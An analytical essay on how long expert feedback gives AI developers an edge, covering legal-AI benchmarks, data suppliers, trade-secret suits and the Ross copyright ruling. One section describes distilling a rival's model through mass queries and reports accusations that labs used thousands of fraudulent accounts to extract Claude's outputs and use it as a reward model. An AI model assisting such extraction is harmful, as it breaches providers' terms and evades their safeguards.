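### Hiring from the same suppliers

Mercor, which supplied some of the lawyers for Harvey's Tenet, also sells to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). The trade publication Human Resources Director (2026) reports, in *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job*, that Mercor has more than 30,000 contractors, who together earn over $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, roughly an hour's pay for a freelance lawyer, so most of them presumably work part-time. By the earlier estimate, Harvey's lawyers cost between $440,000 and $2.2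 million, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. A buyer would also pay Mercor's margin, but a company that can afford to train a large model can probably afford the lawyers too.

A rival that Mercor turned away would have plenty of other suppliers to choose from. Handshake's revenue was running at over $1 billion a year by April 2026, up from $550 million in January. *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, reports that another supplier, AfterQuery, was worth $300 million in April and $3.2 billion in September.

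Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a *Forbes* estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with these suppliers. *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that Mercor earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China. But The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor will open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese customers.

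Politics may restrict sales of expert data to Chinese AI companies before price does. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) quotes the Republican congressman Michael McCaul, who wants suppliers to choose between American government contracts and business with Chinese firms that the Pentagon links to China's military. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that the founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised Mercor for its Chinese sales. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

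China also has its own platforms. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes Alibaba's Siriser, which opened in January 2026, and ByteDance's Xpert, which by its own count has recruited more than 50,000 experts. Tasks can take several hours and generally pay 100 to 500 yuan, though an earlier report gave a range of 300 to 1,000 yuan for specialist work in finance, law and medicine. At seven yuan to the dollar, an expert who spends four hours on a 500-yuan task earns about $18 an hour, a seventh of the $125 assumed for American lawyers. Hiring in China saves money on general skills and Chinese law, but a Shanghai lawyer can't cheaply replace someone who knows how New York courts interpret "material breach".

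A company can try to block its rivals by buying exclusive rights to expert feedback. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that such buyouts occur. But they are expensive for what they prevent. Suppose a supplier spends $1 million producing a set of rubrics that it could sell to four labs for $600,000 each. A buyer who wants sole use has to offer at least $2.4 million. A rival can then commission a comparable set for $1 million plus a margin, possibly from the same lawyers, because exclusivity covers only the files and the lawyers can still use their general skill elsewhere.

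The rival's harder problem is knowing whether it got what it paid for. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a second Huxiu article, describes Chinese orders worth 5 million yuan that pass through layers of subcontractors, which leave the workers with 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Some experts lend their names without doing the work. The first 5% of a delivery may be careful work and the other 95% padding, so a buyer who reads only the start of the file sees nothing wrong. Checking three records at random would expose the padding more than 99.9% of the time, if the reader can recognise bad legal work. The large Chinese developers now train with and without each supplier's data and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help. A rival therefore needs a few trusted experts of its own to check the feedback before it can safely buy from thousands of others.

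### Taking criteria that others have published

Some expert criteria are free to download, including PRBench's rubrics and the public part of Harvey's LAB. The number of public tasks in LAB is about the same as the number of environments Harvey used to train Tenet. If the public tasks work as well for training as those environments did, a rival could avoid most of the cost of lawyers and pay mainly for computing, which cost roughly $1.1 million for Tenet at the assumed price.

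Those rubrics would probably teach a model to work through a client file thoroughly, which seems to be most of what Tenet learned. They can't give the rival a lead over anyone else who downloads them. The rival also needs other tasks for testing, and it inherits any gaps in the rubrics, such as not penalising padding.

### Training on a rival's answers

If a company sells access to its model, a rival can send the model thousands of requests and train its own model to imitate the answers, which reflect what the company's experts taught it. This is a form of distillation. At Tenet's running cost of $5.92 per LAB task, 10,000 answers would cost about $59,000, though a customer would presumably pay more than Harvey does. Having lawyers write 10,000 two-hour memos would cost $2.5 million. If the rival has rubrics for its requests, it can keep only the answers that meet every criterion. Tenet produces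 one such answer for about $30, which would pay for less than fifteen minutes of a lawyer's time.

The rival can also train on the difference that feedback made. It could give the same request to Tenet and its open-weight base model, Kimi K3, then use Tenet's answer as the preferred one and K3's as the rejected one in DPO. Tenet's answer isn't always better, so many of these pairs would be misleading, and a lawyer or a judge would still have to filter them.

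Experiments show that training one model on another's output can transfer a method of working. DeepSeek trained smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that its R1 model had helped produce. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME math problems, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its full reasoning. Several leading companies show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning, so a rival would see that a finished memo mentions a contract's notice period but might never see how the model searched the contract to find it.

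Knowledge transfers less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But tests with known answers showed that the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's style. They had closed little or none of the gap in ability on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well. The models were weak by current standards, so a strong base model would copy more successfully. The result still matters for legal work, because a lay buyer would judge a copy much as the crowd workers did.

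The copy also repeats the original's mistakes. If the first company's lawyers all read indemnities too narrowly, the rival's model will too, and the rival has no record of their reasoning that might help it notice the mistake. Good answers also reveal little about how heavily the experts penalized particular errors. If the original model has learned never to advise terminating a contract early, the rival can't tell whether the experts treated that advice as a fatal error or a small one.

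A rival can try to recover such distinctions by asking the other company's model to judge answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said DeepSeek's requests included grading answers against rubrics, so that Claude served as a reward model. This would let a rival score new answers as well as copy old ones. How much the rival gains depends on whether the expert training improved the model's grading or only its writing.

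OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from using their models' outputs to develop competing models. They can close accounts and sue for breach of contract, but they first have to notice the copying, and a few thousand requests for legal memos look much like the work of a busy law firm. A contract also binds only those who agree to it. Huxiu's second article mentions intermediaries who provide access to models and intercept the data that passes through, and whoever buys those records has no agreement with the model's owner. Copyright gives the owner little help, since American law doesn't protect text without a human author.

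### Leaks, departing staff and trade secrets

A supplier that works for several labs is an obvious target for thieves. Mercor had a data breach in spring 2026. Huxiu's first article reports that 4 terabytes were stolen, that class actions followed, and that Meta paused its work with the company. A client with secure systems can still lose material it shared with a supplier. But a rival that can commission new rubrics for a million dollars has little reason to use stolen ones, because doing so risks a lawsuit and the loss of its own customers.

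More often, knowledge moves between companies when people change jobs, and this is mostly lawful. LawFuel's *Lawyers Are Training AI to Do the Work They Used to Hate* (2026) reports that dozens of associates have left large American firms to become "legal engineers", who help software teams build legal judgement into AI products. A lawyer who has spent a year learning which rubric criteria an AI judge misapplies can use that experience in her next job, but she can't take the rubrics with her.

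Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attributes the rise in these suits to competition for engineers and the weakness of other legal protection for AI. In the United States, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. LAB's public tasks couldn't qualify, but a private rubric could, even if fifty contractors worked on it, provided they had all agreed to keep it confidential. The law also allows independent discovery, so a rival may use the same criteria if its own lawyers arrive at them.

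A company can't win a trade secret case on suspicion alone. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that in June 2026 a California judge permanently dismissed xAI's lawsuit over former xAI employees, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information. Apple has made more specific accusations. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information when they left for OpenAI.

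In September 2025, Scale sued Mercor, a rival supplier, alleging that a former Scale employee who joined Mercor had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers and its strategies for serving them. The lawsuit suggests that suppliers consider this kind of information worth protecting. For example, knowing that a lab will spend $10 million on tax tasks next quarter may be worth more to a competitor than the tasks themselves.

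### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The most important American ruling on copying expert work concerns Ross Intelligence, a start-up that failed five years before the court decided. Ross wanted to build a search engine that would answer legal questions with passages from court judgments. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, an established research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises.

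*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) explains that Ross hired LegalEase to produce about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Harvey uses the same general kind of expert labels for its search system. But the memo writers turned Westlaw headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The new labels Ross paid for therefore largely reproduced the judgement of Westlaw's editors.

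On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. It held that they were original enough for copyright, and that Ross's copying was not fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, sets out how the court weighed the four factors in that test:

1. **Purpose.** Ross never showed users the headnotes, but it used them for the same end as Westlaw, to help researchers find law. This counted against it.
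2. **Nature of the work.** The headnotes were published and largely factual, which slightly favoured Ross.
3. **Amount.** Ross took a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. The court treated each as a complete work and found that Ross hadn't needed them, since it had about ten million free judgments from which to write questions.
4. **Effect on the market.** Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms had switched to it.

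On the third point, the court rejected convenience as an excuse: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the ruling's treatment of merger, a doctrine that denies copyright to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The objection has some force for rubrics, because there are few ways to write "states that the supplier has thirty days from the notice to fix the problem", and owning the copyright in that sentence would come close to owning the requirement itself. A court might protect the choice of fifty criteria and their weights more readily than the wording of any single criterion.

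The ruling binds only federal courts in the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Ross's system also returned existing passages rather than writing new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case, although lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases soon. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the appeals court refused a rehearing on 2 December and that Ross will ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

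For now, a company that copied a competitor's private rubrics to train a rival legal assistant would be in a similar position to Ross. A company whose lawyers wrote their own criteria from statutes and judgments would be much safer. Outsourcing the writing doesn't remove the risk, because Ross didn't dispute on appeal that it was responsible for its contractors' copying. A company that buys rubrics should therefore ask the supplier what material the writers consulted. A small company may also close before the courts decide whether it was right. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit.

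### An archive that its owner may not use

A large law firm has thousands of drafts, the partners' corrections to them, and a record of what happened next, none of which a rival can buy from Mercor. Confidentiality keeps this archive from competitors, but it also restricts the firm, because lawyers can't disclose client information or freely use it for a new purpose. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into an AI tool that learns from what users enter. The rule is stricter for tax preparers, who commit a crime under American federal law if they knowingly use a client's return information for an unauthorised purpose, though the client can consent to many uses.

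Removing names from client files doesn't always hide who the clients are. Someone who knows the software industry might recognise a $458 million purchase with an unusual licence clause. A firm can ask clients for consent, train a separate model for each client on that client's files, or have its lawyers write down the general lesson without the facts. Harvey had experts invent files instead. This is legally simple, but any rival with the money to hire lawyers can do the same.

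Bridgewater was in a better position because its investors labelled articles for the fund's own use, so client confidentiality did not restrict how it used the labels. An outsider could collect most of the same articles but would not know which ones the investors wanted to read. An organisation that makes decisions on its own account, such as a fund, an insurer or an in-house tax department, can generally use its past judgements more freely than a firm that advises others.

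| What the first company has | How a rival could get an equivalent | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Download them | Every other rival can do the same |
| General professional judgement | Hire similar experts | Telling good work from padding |
| Private rubrics | Commission new ones | Money and time; copying the originals invites a lawsuit |
| Its model's answers | Buy access and train on them | Terms of service, hidden reasoning, inherited mistakes |
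| A house standard, such as which small listings matter | Guess it from the product's behaviour | The product may reveal too few decisions |
| Past decisions and their results | Acquire the company, or make similar decisions and wait | Confidentiality, and results that nobody published |

The last row is the hardest to copy because the results often exist nowhere else. In the dispute over whether an indemnity covers the client's own losses, a firm that has seen 40 similar disputes end, 16 of them on the broad reading, can estimate the chance of that reading at 40%, give or take about 15 percentage points. A rival with four published rulings has a margin of nearly 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. The firm may also know what each side paid to settle, which no judgment records.

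A company's expert feedback can be hard to copy and still not be worth copying. Another fund might disagree with Bridgewater about small listings, and a firm's 40 disputes may all involve one unusual industry. A rival needs the private record only if its own customers want the same decisions made in the same way.

### What the experts sell

A lawyer who sells a rubric still has the skill she used to write it. Under Siriser's terms, Alibaba and its partners can adapt an expert's work, train models on it and sell it to others without asking her again or paying her more. Her one fee may therefore cover criteria used to grade thousands of memos, and her employer may later buy a model trained on them. Alibaba also decides whether to accept the work and may refuse to pay for what it rejects. ByteDance's terms for Xpert are similar on acceptance and payment. The terms don't show how often either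 platform refuses to pay, but they leave the expert in a weak position if it does.

Experts who train models may also be selling work that isn't theirs. "Every task has to come from my actual work," said Cuicui, an architect in Shenzhen who trains models after her day job, in a report by the news site Rest of World that Novaknown quotes. An architect's proposal may belong to her employer, and a lawyer's memo may contain a client's secrets. Platforms value this material because it comes from real work, which is also why they may have no right to it. Some trainers asked Rest of World not to name them because they feared how their employers would react.

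Experts disagree about whether they are training their replacements. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist who worked for Mercor, found that after about a week she no longer needed to correct the model. She concluded that "my job is actually making this more of a monster" and left for a job in sales. A software engineer in Shanghai with twenty years' experience started this work in July to avoid being replaced. Cuicui needed the money because her income had halved in five years.

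The legal engineers in LawFuel's article are more cheerful. Hongxi Wang, who left the law firm Pillsbury for the start-up Equall, begins by asking which part of his old job he hated most. Miranda Hatch, formerly of Cleary Gottlieb, helped build a tool that reviews credit agreements in bankruptcies. LawFuel reports that work that took an associate 50 to 100 hours now takes about 15 minutes. Journalists chose to interview these few people, so their views can't show what most experts think. But their circumstances may explain much of the difference. Wang and Hatch work for companies that gain when the software improves, while a contractor paid by the task may have less work once the model has learned what she knows.

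## Estimating how long an advantage from expert feedback lasts

A company can lose its lead even if nobody copies its feedback. Rivals can collect their own, or a new general model may do the same work equally well without any. How soon that happens depends mainly on how much each extra expert judgement improves a model and how fast general models get better at the task.

### Diminishing returns

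Data gives a company a lasting lead only if more of it keeps improving the product. *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) contrasts smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat learns a household's habits within days, so a competitor's thermostat can soon do equally well. A driver-assistance system has to handle rare situations on the road, so a company that has recorded more driving can stay ahead for longer. By the same reasoning, an advantage from expert feedback probably lasts longer for advice on unusual contract clauses than for routine document sorting.

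*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) measured how extra data affected Amazon's weekly sales forecasts. The longer Amazon had sold a product, the better it forecast that product's sales, though each extra week helped less than the one before. Data on more products made almost no difference. The forecasts also improved over the years independently of the amount of data, probably because Amazon's technology got better. If expert feedback works similarly, a thousand more judgements on indemnity clauses may do little to improve a model's tax advice.

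A simple curve shows what diminishing returns mean for a rival. Suppose a model's error rate depends on n, the number of expert judgements it learned from:

error rate = A × n^(−0.3)

Here A depends on the base model and the task. The exponent is only an illustration, and a real project would have to measure its own.

| Rival's data, compared with the leader's | Extra errors | Rival's error rate if the leader's is 10% | Rival's error rate if the leader's is 2% |
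|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 23% | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| A quarter | 52% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| A tenth | 100% | 20.0% | 4.0% |

A client would notice the difference between error rates of 10% and 20% much sooner than one between 2% and 4%. The same lead in data therefore matters less as both models improve, unless each remaining error is very expensive.

The lead also shrinks if both companies collect feedback at the same pace. Suppose the leader has 2,000 judgements, the rival has 1,000, and each adds 1,000 a year. The rival starts out making 23% more errors than the leader, but after five years it has 6,000 judgements to the leader's 7,000 and makes only 5% more errors. The leader can keep its two-to-one ratio if its users supply the feedback and a better product attracts more users. Cursor collects feedback from its users, but a company that can't train on its clients' files has to pay for most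 of its feedback, and so does its rival.

A better base model lowers A. On this curve, halving A has the same effect as collecting ten times the data, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's judgements matches the leader if its base model makes half as many errors. Better base models overtook Harvey's first models in this way.

### Harvey's first lead

OpenAI's *Harvey* describes a custom model for researching case law that OpenAI built with the company Harvey. Harvey had first tried fine-tuning through OpenAI's public service and giving a general model a search tool, but neither worked well enough. The companies then trained a version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with cases from Delaware and expanding to the whole United States. In 2024 they reported that lawyers at ten of the largest law firms preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time over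 those from GPT-4.

The custom model's lead is enormous, but the comparison is an imperfect test of expert feedback. Harvey's lawyers explained to the engineers how case law research works, but most of the material added to the model was case law, which other developers can also obtain. The lawyers who compared the answers usually preferred the custom model's because they were longer and more complete, and lawyers in other studies have favoured longer answers even when they were worse.

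Harvey then built a test that could measure whether later models caught up. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) describes tasks such as drafting a board resolution or finding contradictions in trial exhibits, based on the time entries lawyers write to bill clients. Lawyers wrote a rubric for each task, with deductions for faults such as invented facts.

| Date of report | Systems | Score | Shortfall from 100% |
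|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Harvey's own system | 74% | 26% |
| – | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | about 60% | about 40% |
| May 2025 | Seven models inside Harvey's software | above 74% | below 26% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 | about 90% | about 10% |

The 60% and 90% come from Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026). General models cut their shortfall from 40% to 10% in about 17 months, halving it roughly every nine months. Harvey's 2024 system had a shortfall about a third smaller than theirs, so at that pace general models would have caught up with it in five or six months.

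The date the lead actually ended is less certain. Harvey reported in May 2025 that seven models had overtaken its original system, three of them from companies other than OpenAI. But Harvey had put these models into its own software and optimised them for it, so the result doesn't show that a lawyer could have done as well with an ordinary chatbot. General models on their own had passed 74% by February 2026 at the latest. The lead therefore lasted between a few months and a year and a half.

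One task in the test illustrates how general models caught up on textbook knowledge. American evidence law distinguishes statements that aren't hearsay from hearsay that a court may admit anyway. Early models confused the two groups or even swapped them. By 2026 most models got them right, especially when they could search the web. Lawyers' corrections on this point would have been valuable in 2024 but would add very little now, because the rule is in every evidence textbook.

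As scores approached 90%, the test also left less room for differences between systems. Harvey announced new sets of tasks for particular countries and practice areas, and in May 2026 it released LAB, which was far harder.

### A harder test and a shorter lead

LAB scores have risen quickly since then, though several versions of the test are in use. The table gives all-pass rates.

| Date of report, 2026 | Model | All-pass rate | Source of the score |
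|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7, best of those tested | 7.1% | Harvey |
| August | Kimi K3 | 10.8% | Vals AI, first version |
| August | Tenet, which is K3 after Harvey's training | 19.7% | Harvey |
| November | Kimi K3 | 12.9% | Vals AI, version 1.1 |
| November | Muse Ember | 25.0% | Vals AI, version 1.1 |
| November | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | Vals AI, version 1.1 |

Vals AI warns against comparing version 1.1 with its earlier scores or with those of Artificial Analysis. But K3 has scores on both of Vals AI's versions, which allows a rough conversion. Its score rose by 2.1 percentage points, or about a fifth, with no change in the model. A similar rise would take Tenet to between 22% and 24%, which would put it fifth or sixth on the November list. With only 120 tasks, each score has a margin of error of almost eight points, so Tenet might be as good as the leaders but is unlikely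 to be much better.

Even in August, Tenet was second on LAB, according to Harvey, though it was first on the contracts version of the test. Tenet was cheap for its quality at $5.92 per task, but by November Muse Ember was completing a quarter of the tasks at an average cost of 12 cents each.

Measuring how fast errors are falling requires converting all-pass rates into error rates per criterion. Earlier LAB results suggested that a task's 50 or so criteria behave like about 30 independent ones. If a model passes every criterion on a share p of tasks, its error rate on each of those 30 is about 1 − p^(1/30). That gives 8.4% for Opus 4.7, 7.2% for K3, 5.3% for Tenet and 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The best general model's error rate halved in about six months, or closer to seven after allowing for the change of version. Tenet's error rate was 26% lower than K3's. At the general models' rate of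 progress, an advantage of that size lasts about three months, only a month longer than Tenet's training took.

General models could catch up this fast partly because of what LAB rewards. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) compared how models worked with how well they did. The all-pass rate was 1.5 points higher on average when a model checked its draft and then revised it, and 1.2 points lower when it never reviewed the draft. These are correlations, and the better models may simply check their work more often. But checking a draft is useful in any office job, so a developer can teach it without hiring lawyers. Tenet's training seems to have taught mostly this kind of thoroughness.

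Progress is very uneven between developers, though. On Vals AI's version 1.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.1% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, scored 16.3%. That gain is slightly larger than the one Tenet got from Harvey's training. But Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 11.7%, no better than K3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 5.0%. A law firm that can use only one developer's models may therefore keep its advantage for much longer than the best scores suggest, or lose all of it when that developer releases a new model.

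Harvey can also repeat the training on a better base model. In November it reported an all-pass rate of 30.3% after training another open-weight model the same way. That is about three points above Gemini 4 Argon, or four tasks out of 120, though the comparison is fair only if both models faced the same version of the test and the same judges. The result still suggests that the rubrics can remain useful after a model trained on them is replaced. Harvey has already paid its lawyers, so a second round of training mostly requires more computing, unless the new model already meets most of the criteria.

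Meanwhile, the companies that make general models have started to specialise. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) covers OpenAI's entry into the legal market in September. The November version, Astra for Law 6.2, leads Artificial Analysis's current ranking, 5.8 points (about seven tasks) ahead of the general model GPT-6.2 Astra. The legal version has a built-in index for searching legal material, so the gap may come from better access to the law and is weak evidence about the value of lawyers' feedback. OpenAI now competes with Harvey, which also uses OpenAI's models.

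### A standard that nobody has published

A general model can learn hearsay rules from published text, but it can't learn from it which articles Bridgewater's investors want to read. Successive frontier models have barely improved at the fund's sorting tasks, even as general models got much better at legal work.

The model Bridgewater trained made 29.8% fewer errors than GPT-5.5. That advantage lasts six months if general models halve their errors every year, but almost seven years if they reduce them by only 5% a year. Bridgewater may therefore have gained much more from its labels than Harvey did from Tenet, although its accuracy rose by fewer points.

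Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* makes the stronger claim that no standalone AI lab can match four assets the fund calls "irreplaceable": its database of economic and market data, its written reasoning about how markets behave, expert feedback from leading investors, and its relationships with large pools of capital. This is believable for the four together but harder to accept for the feedback alone, since written instructions helped more than training did on the sorting tasks, and a newer model might follow the same instructions better.

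One of Harvey's experiments shows how a general model can use private knowledge that it never saw in training. Harvey and a start-up called Engram trained a small Qwen model on about 100 million tokens of invented client files to mimic years of experience at the firm. The model met over 15% more criteria than before, and its cost per query was 90% lower than that of leading models. But its work was only competitive with theirs in quality, because they could search the same files. Private files give a firm an advantage over outsiders who can't read them, but a model trained on those files won't necessarily do better than a general model that can search them.

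Private judgements also go out of date. Bridgewater stresses that markets constantly change, so a label from 1996 may be less useful than one from last year. Suppose labels lose 20% of their value every year. A fund that has collected the same number of labels every year for fifty years then has the equivalent of five years of fresh labels, and a rival that has collected at the same rate for five years has the equivalent of 3.4. On the earlier curve, the rival makes 13% more errors. If labels never lost value, the older fund would have ten times as much useful data and the rival would make twice as many errors. The more the experts' standard changes, the less a long history helps, and the more a company has to keep paying for new judgements to stay ahead.

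Some records keep their value. A law firm that has records of how 40 indemnity disputes ended can use those results until a court settles the disputed question or clients start writing the clause differently.

### Advantages outside the model

Harvey's president, Gabe Pereyra, gives much less weight to owning the best model. In *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*, he says that training used to be a poor investment for companies like his because the next general model quickly matched the gains. Strong open-weight models have changed his mind, but he still calls post-training "one small input into this broader system".

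The rest of that system includes software that runs many models for customers in 60 countries, with a fallback when one fails. It also includes tools for coordinating the twenty or thirty people who may work on one client's case for six months. Pereyra advises other companies to go deeper into one profession than a general product would. He had expected customers to be happy with whichever model was best, but found that they had different preferences and that different models were good at different things.

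Harvey even helps its suppliers catch up. It shares data with the companies that make general models because better models improve its product, and it publishes some of its synthetic data and tests. This would make little sense if its advantage came from rubrics. But lawyers may buy Harvey's product for other reasons, and then Harvey benefits when a general model scores higher on LAB, because it can sell them that model too.

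Harvey's growth fits this view. Investors valued the company at $715 million around the time it built the case law model, according to OpenAI. General models have since passed its 2024 system, yet Harvey has raised money at a valuation of $11 billion. Harvey didn't need to keep its first lead in order to grow, but its valuation is weak evidence about why it grew, because valuations reflect what investors expect and enthusiasm for AI has raised the valuations of many companies.

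Trust may be part of the explanation. A large law firm must satisfy itself and its clients that a supplier will protect confidential files, and it can't repeat that work every time a new model tops a ranking. Pereyra says trust builds slowly when training is involved. Harvey would ask firms to let it train on client data, the firms would ask for proof that the training worked, and Harvey couldn't provide proof without the data. Synthetic files let Harvey demonstrate the method without client data, and Pereyra reports that firms are now asking to try it on their own material.

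Pereyra thinks the valuable data will be what law firms use to train their own systems on how they work. If he is right, much of the lasting advantage belongs to the firms, and Harvey earns its money by helping them use it. Pereyra sells that service, so he has a financial interest in this view. But he and Bridgewater both expect private judgements to provide an advantage for longer than general professional skill does. They differ mainly on who owns the judgements.

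Expert feedback can also remain useful for testing models after it stops being useful for training them. Harvey runs each new model through automated tests and side-by-side comparisons before deciding where to use it. A company with good private tests can switch to a better model within days, while a competitor without them has to rely on public rankings. Pereyra warns that a model can do very well on Harvey's benchmarks and still perform badly in ordinary use, such as when someone asks for an email instead of a contract review. The tests therefore need to reflect what customers do, which is difficult for a company that is not allowed to look at their files.

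### Calculating the life of a lead

A company can make its own estimate before it pays for a large project, or after a small trial:

1. Have experts mark a few hundred recent tasks, and have them mark some of the tasks twice. Keep all of them out of training and away from suppliers.
2. Test the company's trained model and the best general models. Give the general models the experts' written instructions and access to the same documents.
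3. Test several older general models as well, and work out how long general models have taken to halve their error rate on these tasks.
4. Calculate how long general models will need to catch up, using the formula below.
5. Estimate how long a rival would need to copy the feedback or buy an equivalent. The lead ends at the earlier of the two dates.
6. Repeat the test whenever an important new model comes out.

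The formula is

time to catch up = halving time × log₂(general model's error rate / trained model's error rate)

| Trained model's advantage | Errors halve every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% fewer errors | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| 30% fewer errors | 3 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| 50% fewer errors | 6 months | 12 months | 3 years |
| 75% fewer errors | 12 months | 2 years | 6 years |

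A company should estimate the halving time from its own tasks. On Harvey's tests, it was about nine months for BigLaw Bench and six or seven months for LAB, but it may be many years for an unpublished standard. A general ranking of models is a poor substitute, as Claude Fable 5.2's score on LAB shows.

Disagreement among the experts also affects the estimate, which is why it helps to mark some tasks twice. Bridgewater's model disagreed with the investors on 15.3% of examples and GPT-5.5 on 21.8%. If 10 percentage points of each rate come from the investors' own inconsistency, which no model can remove, the avoidable error rates are 5.3% and 11.8%. General models that halve their avoidable errors every year would then need about 14 months to catch up, more than twice as long as in the simple calculation.

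A small test can't measure slow progress reliably. Suppose last year's best general model got 26% of 500 examples wrong and this year's gets 22% wrong. At that rate, the error rate would halve in about four years. But if the two scores are treated as independent samples, the true halving time could plausibly be anything from under two years to never. Comparing the two models' errors example by example narrows the range, and testing five or six generations of models narrows it further. Even then, one release can break the trend, as GPT-6.2 Astra did by more than doubling its predecessor's LAB score.

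A cost advantage has to be estimated separately from an accuracy advantage. Bridgewater's model was 13.8 times cheaper to run than GPT-5.5. If the price of equally good general models halves every year, that saving would take nearly four years to disappear. The fund could therefore still have a reason to use its model long after it stopped being more accurate. Muse Ember's price of 12 cents per legal task suggests that prices can sometimes fall much faster.

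The company should also count the lead from the date the project begins. Suppose it aims for 30% fewer errors than today's best general model, and general models halve their errors every year. General models would then catch up in about six months. If collecting the feedback takes two months and training takes another two, only two months of the lead remain when lawyers start using the model. For a project that costs $1.5 million, the lead would have to be worth $750,000 a month to cover the cost. The company could do better by preparing the rubrics first and training as soon as a strong new base model is available, since the rubrics will probably lose value more slowly than the model.

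If general models aren't improving on the task, the formula gives no end date. The lead then lasts until someone copies the labels, finds equally good ones or persuades the experts to leave, or until the experts change their minds about what good work looks like.
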